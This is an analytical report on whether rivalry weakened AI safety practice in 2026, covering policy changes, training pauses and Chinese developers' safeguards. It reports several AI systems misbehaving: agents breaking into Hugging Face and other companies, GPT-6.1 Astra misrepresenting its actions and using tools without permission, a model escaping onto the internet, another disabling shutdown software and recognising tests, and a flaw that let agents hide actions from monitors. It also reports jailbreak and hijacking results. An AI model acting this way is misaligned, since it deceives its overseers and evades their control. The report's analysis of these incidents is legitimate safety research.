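Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their safety policies so that some precautions depend on what their rivals do. In 2026 both companies also held back valuable work for safety reasons while competing closely for first place. The formal models predict the weaker policies better than the pauses. It matters who attributes each decision to rivalry, because a company can blame its competitors for something it wanted to do anyway.

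### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of more dangerous models to stronger safeguards. The policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its models improved faster than its safeguards, regardless of what anyone else did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise. It attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that the total danger depends on several developers, so if a careful one stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. This applies the argument for staying ahead to the company's own promises. Anthropic now separates the measures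 it plans to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones, which it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone.

An appendix on competitors lists what Anthropic still promises. The first two rows apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
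|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clearly no competitor is about to | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is no longer significant |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, clearly has strong safety measures | Delay until Anthropic's own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

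The table has no row for a close contest in which one rival is careless, and Anthropic promises no delay in that situation, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Even when Anthropic is ahead, it promises to delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic judges this for itself, and the appendix gives no number of months that would count as significant. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

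The evidence that rivalry caused the change is unusually direct, though it comes from the company. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". So it was responding to rivalry it expected, and it did not claim that any particular competitor had forced the change.

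Anthropic may have had reasons other than competition. It says it had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models whose abilities nobody could describe in advance. It had also loosened earlier versions of its safety policy without mentioning rivals. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that frequent tests were crowding out thorough ones. In May 2025 it decided that its then-current security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the risk. Both explanations are plausible, but the changes also saved the company work.

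Politics may have contributed too. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes a company blog post complaining that policymakers now favoured competitiveness and growth over safety. A company that keeps a promise to stop is at a greater disadvantage when no law binds its rivals. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which came to a head in the same week, is a weak explanation for a change to the rules on training because it concerned military uses of Claude.

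It is less clear how much safety Anthropic gave up. The research organisation GovAI at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, but its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any safeguard it already had. Anthropic also began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says he would rather a company openly withdraw a promise than break it. He approves of another critic's remark that Anthropic had stopped pretending it would pause alone, which, if right, means the old promise was worth little. Version 3.0 is still the clearest case of a leading company weakening a commitment because of its rivals, though that commitment was about future models.

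### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for tracking abilities that could cause severe harm and deciding what protection they need. When it announced the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements."

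OpenAI set four conditions for adjusting its safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger in the world had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably meaning more protective than those of the rival it was responding to.

The reasoning behind the clause is that a strict safeguard achieves less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards rate 3. Criminals will use the rival's model, so lowering OpenAI's safeguards to 5 might add little harm. But if every other company follows the same rule, all could drift down towards 3, and the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for everyone. The condition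 on overall risk should limit this drift, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and each small reduction can look harmless when others have already made theirs.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. It also reported that the new framework changed testing for disinformation that could undermine democracy from mandatory to voluntary. The clause on rivals does not explain that change, so not everything OpenAI loosened in April 2025 can be attributed to competition.

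Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking abilities, may have given OpenAI an occasion to use the clause, but OpenAI tightened its requirements instead. On 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra* placed OpenAI's model Astra in the framework's "Critical" category for cyberattack, which requires stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model OpenAI had put in that category. This suggests that OpenAI was not looking for an excuse to loosen its rules, though the test was imperfect because OpenAI may not regard Z.ai as a frontier developer and GLM-5.3 was probably weaker than Astra.

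### Shorter testing and the rewards for speed

Less testing before release would be a more direct sign of haste than a clause about hypothetical rivals. In 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. Those reports cover models several generations older than the current ones, and they don't establish why the reviews became shorter. OpenAI was hurrying to compete, but it was also automating many of its tests, and an automated test can check as much in less time. The shorter reviews are therefore evidence of relaxed safeguards only if OpenAI also tested less.

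OpenAI continued to release models very frequently in 2026. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company released GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models later that month, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Although only weeks separated the versions, internal tests still found faults serious enough for OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

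The rewards for speed are very large. In September 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies would spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. To earn a return on that money, a leading developer has to outpace its competitors and keep customers from switching to cheaper open-weight models. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell in the week after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown.

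These figures show that the companies have a motive to cut corners, but not that they have done so. When investors mark down the whole industry, they aren't favoring careless companies over careful ones. Mills notes that companies could face civil or criminal liability for unsafe products, which also gives them a financial reason to be cautious.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI halted work three times over the next two months.

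| OpenAI's decision | Duration | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pause part of the training of its latest models meant for release, announced on 18 August | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach, and early evidence that Astra could be very dangerous in cyberattack |
| Pause the training and internal use of its most capable models, from 20 September | 11 days | A research model got onto the internet through a configuration error |
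| Cancel the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September | Permanent, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | The model misrepresented its actions and exceeded its authority |

The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no monetary figure, but estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That is far above Astral Codex Ten's estimate that safety measures would set America back 1 to 2 percent in the race, though OpenAI's figure covers only the work it monitors. The trade-off between speed and safety can therefore be considerable for some kinds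 of work.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said people would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

OpenAI said the August measures were part of a wider tightening and not solely a response to the breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but the timing suggests the breach mattered a great deal. OpenAI says that before August it focused its monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous, and did not monitor every model that used tools. Competition might explain this gap, since monitoring everything is expensive. But OpenAI may also have underestimated what its models could do, and Business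 Today reports that the breach made the company realise its safety assumptions were too weak.

The September pause ended on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents search for ways out of its test systems, repaired the flaws they found and blocked internet access. It announced the restart only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had reported further weaknesses from a trial review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its released products' safeguards, but that the two groups had not checked the repairs.

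The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, at most about a seventh of the American lead over China. OpenAI was more exposed to competition from Anthropic, which released Claude Sonnet 5.5 during the September pause. However, OpenAI kept selling products, launching GPT-6 Astra soon after the August pause and, by Gangwar's dates, two smaller GPT-6 models during the September one. OpenAI says some research also continued in August. The pauses therefore set OpenAI back, but by less than the word "pause" suggests.

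### The shelved release

OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the decision became public on the day Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 and just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model misled users about its actions more often than earlier versions did. It also used outside tools without asking permission. A company that cared only about keeping up with its rivals might have released it anyway.

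But these faults would also have made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product, since few businesses want software that does things they did not authorise and then misdescribes them. OpenAI also faced a Senate hearing that week and a lawsuit in which Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from releasing new models without outside safety checks. The decision may have been sincere, but it does not show that OpenAI would give up a model that customers liked and that posed risks only to other people.

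The delay was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the cancellation became public and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI claimed the new model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). To judge whether the extra weeks made the model safer, outsiders would need to compare both versions on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

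### What Anthropic, Meta and Google did

Other leading companies also had accidents in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google during tests. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found its own cases. This resembles Choi and colleagues' model, in which a firm learns about the safety of its own product from a rival's failure.

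On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI had also paused some of its training that month, so neither company was slowing down entirely alone. Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. According to ETV Bharat, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay in September while implying that the industry did not need to slow down. He had an obvious interest in presenting Meta as careful without a new rule, and the delay alone does not show how ready the model was.

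A Gemini model broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. For those four months, customers and regulators could not press Google to respond, and its competitors could not learn from the accident. As this case shows, the public record is limited to the accidents and pauses that companies disclose or journalists discover.

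On 30 November Dario Amodei said Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on stronger models to safety projects. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. The staff transfer is better evidence of a safety motive than the pretraining delay, because a company that was merely short of chips would have less reason to take so many engineers off its main work.

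Anthropic was also in a good position to wait. It had just raised $81 billion in its share sale, and it led OpenAI on Epoch AI's index in November. The delay therefore fits the prediction that a leader gives up part of its lead for safety. But Amodei gave a new starting month without naming a problem that Anthropic had to solve first. If training begins in January whether or not the safety work has succeeded, the delay will only have given Anthropic more time for that work.

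Accounts also differ on how much Anthropic stopped. Rojas reports no change to the availability of its current models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models as well, and quotes Amodei on "costly delays". The company's market value was about $1.3 trillion by then, down from $2 trillion on its first day of trading on 19 November. That drop is poor evidence of how investors judged the delay, because AI shares had been falling generally. OpenAI had resumed training two months earlier and postponed its own share sale until 2027. The postponement may be another disadvantage of caution, since Altman had said in September that safety concerns would delay the sale, but weak markets can also delay a listing.

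### Why the promises weakened but the pauses happened

In February, Anthropic said it could not commit to following its strictest recommendations unilaterally. In November, it delayed a model without waiting for its competitors to do the same. The two are compatible because a company that slows down by choice can speed up again when a rival gets close, which a binding promise would prevent. OpenAI has kept a similar freedom. It says it will slow or stop whenever it finds that continuing would be unacceptably risky, but it decides for itself which risks are unacceptable.

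Rivalry therefore seems to have affected promises about the future more than present precautions. The example of two developers from the start of the debate can explain why, if it includes the consequences of a visible accident. In the original example, developer A goes fast when half the difference in value between first and second place, (*W* − *L*)/2, is greater than the added danger *d*. A visible accident can add a penalty *f*, such as a lawsuit, lost customers or a Senate hearing, that falls only on the company that went fast. A then goes fast only when (*W* − *L*)/2 is greater than *d* + *f*. If *W* is 10, *L* is 0 and *d* is 2, A slows down once *f* is more than 3, whatever its rival does.

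Shortly after an accident, *f* is large, but it is much smaller for dangers that nobody has seen yet, which are the kind that safety policies for future models are meant to prevent. On this account, companies will be most careful to avoid repeating recent mistakes and least careful to avoid new ones. This pattern is tolerable if the first accident of each kind is small, as the 2026 break-ins were compared with a global catastrophe, but it would not protect against a first accident that was catastrophic.

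The accidents may also have changed how dangerous the companies believed their models were, as well as the consequences of carelessness. If OpenAI learned that its models were more dangerous than it had thought, it will probably keep its new monitoring after the lawsuits and hearings are over. If it was mainly responding to outside pressure, it will probably cut back the monitoring as attention fades, especially if a competitor gets ahead. By early December 2026, too little time had passed to tell which.

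### Evidence that only the companies have

Drafts and board papers on Anthropic's version 3.0 would show when someone first proposed dropping the promise to pause, whether safety staff objected, and whether the company considered a smaller change, such as promising to pause for no more than three months. If Anthropic rejected that option because a competitor was close, rivalry would be a convincing explanation. If its main concern was that nobody could define the required safeguards, the collective action problem would look more like a justification added later.

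Testing records could show whether competition is the reason for shorter reviews. For each model, a company could disclose how much testing it planned, how much it did, and whether it moved the release date after learning of a rival's launch. If testing repeatedly shrank after such news, that would suggest competition was the cause. If it shrank just as much in months without such news, automation or a general wish to save money would be more likely.

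Much of the relevant discussion may never have been recorded in a formal document. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to its employees, told Mills that people inside the companies keep asking one another whether they should stop. Interviews with these people would help, though those who have left may remember the debate differently from those who stayed.

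Anthropic has committed to publishing a report every three to six months that explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. These reports offer partial evidence about whether it has relaxed its safeguards to keep up with rivals. Anthropic can remove sensitive passages from the public version, but it must show the full report to its regular staff. Any outside reviewer who examines a report must also say publicly whether the removals were reasonable. Staff and outside reviewers would be best placed to notice if pressure from a rival had decided whether Anthropic went ahead with a model and the report had left that out.

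## Whether trailing developers are less careful

Few trailing developers publish anything like Anthropic's risk reports, so outsiders have to judge them from ratings, government tests and scattered disclosures. Most of this evidence suggests that they take fewer precautions than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The laggard model predicts that they do so because they are behind, but this is harder to show because they also differ from the leaders in money, company culture and the laws that apply to them.

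### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table shows the overall scores and the results most relevant to everyday precautions. The testing grade covers tests for dangerous capabilities, both those run by the company and those run by outsiders. The harms grade covers scores on standard safety tests, protection of users, known incidents and military use.

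| Company | Overall score | Published safety framework | Testing | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | F | F |

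The three companies that Gul counts as contenders for first place in ability also have the three highest safety scores, averaging 2.3 compared with about 0.75 for the other six. Nationality does not explain the whole difference, because the three companies with failing scores are American (xAI), Chinese (DeepSeek) and French (Mistral).

The size of the difference depends on what the panel was grading. Z.ai and Alibaba failed on testing, but on harms they came just below OpenAI and Google and well above Meta and xAI. The testing grade depends heavily on what a company chooses to publish, while the harms grade rests partly on tests that outsiders can run. Z.ai and Alibaba therefore look worst where the panel had to rely on what they disclosed. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice.

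A published framework is not a reliable sign of care either. xAI has one, but the panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking the framework's danger thresholds to release decisions. Z.ai has no framework, but it has a dedicated safety team and was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. The leaders' frameworks have also weakened. According to the panel, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all retreated from earlier promises to pause. One member thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board", which suggests that a leader can lower the standard for the companies behind it.

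The institute wants to change how companies behave as well as measure it. *AI Safety Index* (2026), a two-page summary, says the institute hopes to create "reputational pressure" against putting profits before safety. The index's indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both belong to the information-sharing area, so they cannot explain the low grades for testing. Elon Musk was an early supporter of the institute, according to LexisNexis, but his company xAI still failed.

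The evidence also stops before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and several Chinese companies published new safety work in the autumn. Both events would probably have narrowed the gap.

### Safety results at release

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, searched for published safety results for 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the firm found results for 31 models, only nine of which had them by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattack, biology and loss of control.

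The 3.6 percent figure makes these companies look more secretive than they are. As Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains, SemiAnalysis counted a result only for the exact model the company tested, not for other sizes or versions. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published a thorough report on the largest would score 10 percent. The total also includes 116 research models. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so its count cannot show how much more the leaders disclose.

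SemiAnalysis also cautioned that a developer may have run safety tests even if it published no results. DeepSeek says that it evaluates its models for safety and has testers attack them. But customers and regulators cannot check unpublished tests, and even published tests may make the company that designed them look better than it is. DeepSeek's own results showed its V4 Pro model to be about as capable as American models released two months before it. CAISI (2026), which had committed to a set of tests in advance, found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was released eight months before it. A company could choose its safety tests just as selectively.

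Leading developers can also fall short on independent review. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that almost no company secured a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their outside testers. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do have established arrangements for outside testing, which most trailing companies lack.

The time between training and release is a poor measure of care, because a company can use a model heavily before releasing it. A delay shows caution only if the company restricts the model in the meantime. Leading companies often hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do, but OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so some of the delay exposed its own systems to a model that outsiders had not finished testing.

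### Resistance to harmful requests

CAISI found DeepSeek's models much less resistant to misuse than American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that in September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

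CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker feeds an AI agent instructions that divert it from its user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

The US government had a stake in this result, which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented as proof that "American AI dominates". The method may also have favoured the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran model weights locally instead of using developers' own services. This removed any filters that DeepSeek adds to its service, but GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, whose weights are secret, may have kept some of theirs.

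Missing filters are unlikely to explain all of the difference between 94 and 8 percent. One of the American models in the evaluation, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights, and TechRepublic reports compliance rates of 5 to 12 percent for American models. People who download DeepSeek's weights also get the model without filters, so the unfiltered result is the relevant one for them.

These DeepSeek models are now more than a year old, and CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro in spring 2026 covered ability and cost, not safeguards. Fangcun AI, a Chinese group, has since tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model behaved more safely than earlier versions but still sometimes disabled software meant to shut it down. *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an article in a Chinese state-run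 newspaper, reports that it came close to leading closed models in several areas of safety.

Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek and used the same public service as ordinary customers. It hopes to develop safety products, so it gains from drawing attention to problems but not from praising DeepSeek. It warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. DeepSeek has probably improved, but Fangcun's tests differed from CAISI's, so they cannot show how far the 94 percent figure has fallen.

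Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks. The institutes had switched off the safeguards on the American models they tested to measure those models' full ability, so the evaluation does not show whether K3's safeguards were weaker.

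It does show that K3 was less able to do harm. Across 41 tasks, K3 never built an exploit that let an attacker run any code they chose, whereas the best American models did so in about 20. K3 did complete an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. A trailing company can therefore take fewer precautions with a model and still create less danger than a leader whose safeguards failed.

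### Copying the leaders

Unlike a missing safety report, distillation is a direct consequence of being behind, because only a trailing developer has a stronger model to copy. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but it has described how Chinese companies distilled Claude through resellers, which spread requests over many accounts and replaced those that Anthropic banned. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

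MiniMax made 13 million exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million, and DeepSeek about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger distillation campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. ChinaTalk reports that in September Anthropic described an Alibaba campaign of 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. Anthropic also said that Xiaomi, a phone maker with its own AI models, had collected customers' coding sessions with Claude. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one distillation case reached a model of the Fable or Mythos class, Anthropic's most capable.

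OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. The people behind this campaign used special prompts to expose the reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before an answer, which OpenAI normally hides. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that the campaign began on 1 July, reached up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, and ended by 28 July. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but could not tell whether everyone involved belonged to it.

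Business Today says the campaign may have helped train Kimi K3. A large contribution is unlikely, because K3 came out on 16 July, more than a week before the campaign peaked. The White House science office separately accused Moonshot that month of using data from Claude to improve K3, according to Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026). Researchers objected that there was no evidence K3 relied on distillation, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

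DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The firmest denial came from China's embassy, which rejected the accusations against Moonshot. Anthropic says it used technical records to trace accounts, in some cases to named researchers. That evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the chip controls that limit them.

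If the accusations are true, several trailing companies evaded rules to catch up, which is rogue conduct in a limited sense. This does not mean they would accept a risk of mass harm. Breaking a rival's terms of service endangers the rival's revenue, and a company might do that while testing its own models carefully.

### Why a copy may lack the original's safeguards

A company such as Anthropic trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, uses separate filters to check what goes in and comes out, and watches accounts for misuse. A trailing developer that distils the model trains its own model on the answers, which cannot reproduce the filters and account checks because these are outside the original model. The copy can learn to refuse, but only if the developer asks dangerous questions and keeps the refusals in its training data.

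The campaigns Anthropic described focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Training a copy on good answers in these areas can make it better at coding, and so at hacking, without teaching it when to refuse. A company that wanted to catch up quickly would have little reason to collect refusals as well.

A trailing developer can still copy restrictions when it wants them. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write safe replies to questions about dissidents and Chinese leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects. The same method could produce examples of refusing to help with a weapon. Whether a distilled model has safeguards therefore depends partly on what its developer, customers and government demand.

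Anthropic writes that illicit copies are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" but gives no measurement. Researchers could measure this by training two copies of the same model, one on answers from a leading developer's model and the other on ordinary data, then comparing their skill at dangerous tasks and how often they refuse. CAISI's results for DeepSeek cannot show whether copying weakens safeguards, because DeepSeek might have produced a poorly protected model without copying anyone.

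### A change in Chinese practice

*The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), by the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke, describes a burst of safety work in China in the weeks before December. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests for extreme risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control, though the model had been public since the spring. Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship and kept a stronger version closed.

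Some of these steps could have commercial motives. Alibaba, for example, can charge for access to a closed model. Moonshot's decision to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro is better evidence of care, because some customers would have wanted that ability. Z.ai carried out security reviews and released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages, but Anthropic's researchers were still able to weaken the model's refusals.

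The Chinese government is also paying more attention to these dangers. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September, warns that models might deceive the people testing them, hide what they can do or take resources without permission. Officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life of an AI system. Thorbecke argues that a party so concerned with control has little reason to tolerate machines that might escape it. But according to SemiAnalysis, the framework creates no mandatory duties that depend on a model's abilities. China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, so a Chinese company can obey them without publishing any tests for dangerous capabilities.

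### Where the worst known accidents happened

The most serious known accidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside organisations, mostly involved leading developers' models. This counts against the idea that trailing companies are the main source of danger. The pattern is partly explained by the leaders' models being more capable, since a model that cannot build a working exploit is less likely to break into anything, however carelessly its developer tests it.

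Secrecy may also be part of the explanation. Colville explains in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that since 2025 China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Chinese developers' technical papers describe agents that misused network access they already had and sometimes crashed the company's own systems, but none of the papers Colville discusses describes a break-in outside the company. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3, but removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases.

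American law does not guarantee public disclosure either, and Google waited four months to admit its own break-ins. The known cases show that the leaders' precautions failed, but not that trailing companies had fewer accidents relative to their models' capabilities.

Trailing companies have also caused harm that requires no exceptional hacking ability. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave xAI its failing grade for harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of children. OpenAI, a leading developer, faces lawsuits over deaths that families blame on its chatbot, so this kind of harm is not confined to trailing companies.

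### Being behind, or something else

Comparing companies in the same country removes some of the effect of law. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta and xAI average 1.0, less than half the average of the three American leaders, and Chinese law cannot explain that difference. Stricter regulation does not guarantee better practice either, since Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, a leader in regulating AI.

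Money alone doesn't explain the ranking. Alibaba is far richer than Z.ai, but their safety scores are almost identical. Meta has vast resources but scores far below Anthropic. A shortage of staff may still matter for DeepSeek, which is far smaller than Anthropic and would have to assign a larger share of its employees to do the same safety work.

Company culture seems to matter more than whether a company is trailing. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta's grade rose from D to D+ and xAI's fell from D to F, although both remained behind the leaders. Mistral's executives play down the dangers of frontier AI, according to the panel, so they might invest little in preventing them even if Mistral were leading. Several of Anthropic's precautions date from before it led on Epoch AI's index.

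Leaders' models are also more dangerous, so they need more testing. A fairer comparison would match models by ability instead of by date. For example, CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, so researchers could compare DeepSeek's precautions for V4 Pro with OpenAI's for GPT-5 at its release. If DeepSeek's were weaker, a difference in the models' abilities could not explain it.

Chinese developers also compete with each other. Moonshot may hurry because it fears that DeepSeek or Alibaba will release a better model first. This pressure would remain even if China took the lead.

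Changes within one company over time would be more informative. In late 2026, China was at risk of falling further behind, yet its companies published more safety work. A simple version of the laggard claim predicts the opposite. Stafford and colleagues' model allows a laggard with poor prospects to stop gambling, but Chinese companies were still releasing new models, so government pressure is a more likely explanation than their having given up. A few weeks of announcements are too little evidence to settle this. SemiAnalysis has release dates for 857 models, which researchers could use to check whether a company that falls further behind then publishes fewer safety results before its launches.

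## What weaker states and armed groups would gain from dangerous capabilities

Unlike DeepSeek, Meta and the other trailing developers, most governments have not entered the frontier AI contest, and no known criminal or terrorist group has either. A government may want to break into a neighbour's networks because it fears the neighbour, and a gang may want to do so for money. To see whether the leaders' rivalry adds to such motives, we can ask whether an outside actor would still want a dangerous capability if the leaders stopped competing. If it would, the rivalry did not create that desire, though it may affect how easily the actor gets the capability.

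### What a state can do if it cannot keep up

The easiest option for a weaker state is to rely on an ally's protection, which works as long as the ally is strong and seems likely to keep its word. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War but relied on American ones. If an ally shared its best defensive AI in the same way, a weaker state would have less reason to risk pursuing dangerous capabilities itself.

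Rich countries with few AI researchers can buy access to chips and models. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* describes how the United Arab Emirates spent years persuading American officials to sell it the best AI chips, until the Trump administration gave it the same access as European countries. Such buyers still depend on decisions made abroad. OpenAI was to be the first tenant of a huge data-centre complex planned in the Emirates, but it had not signed a lease by September 2026.

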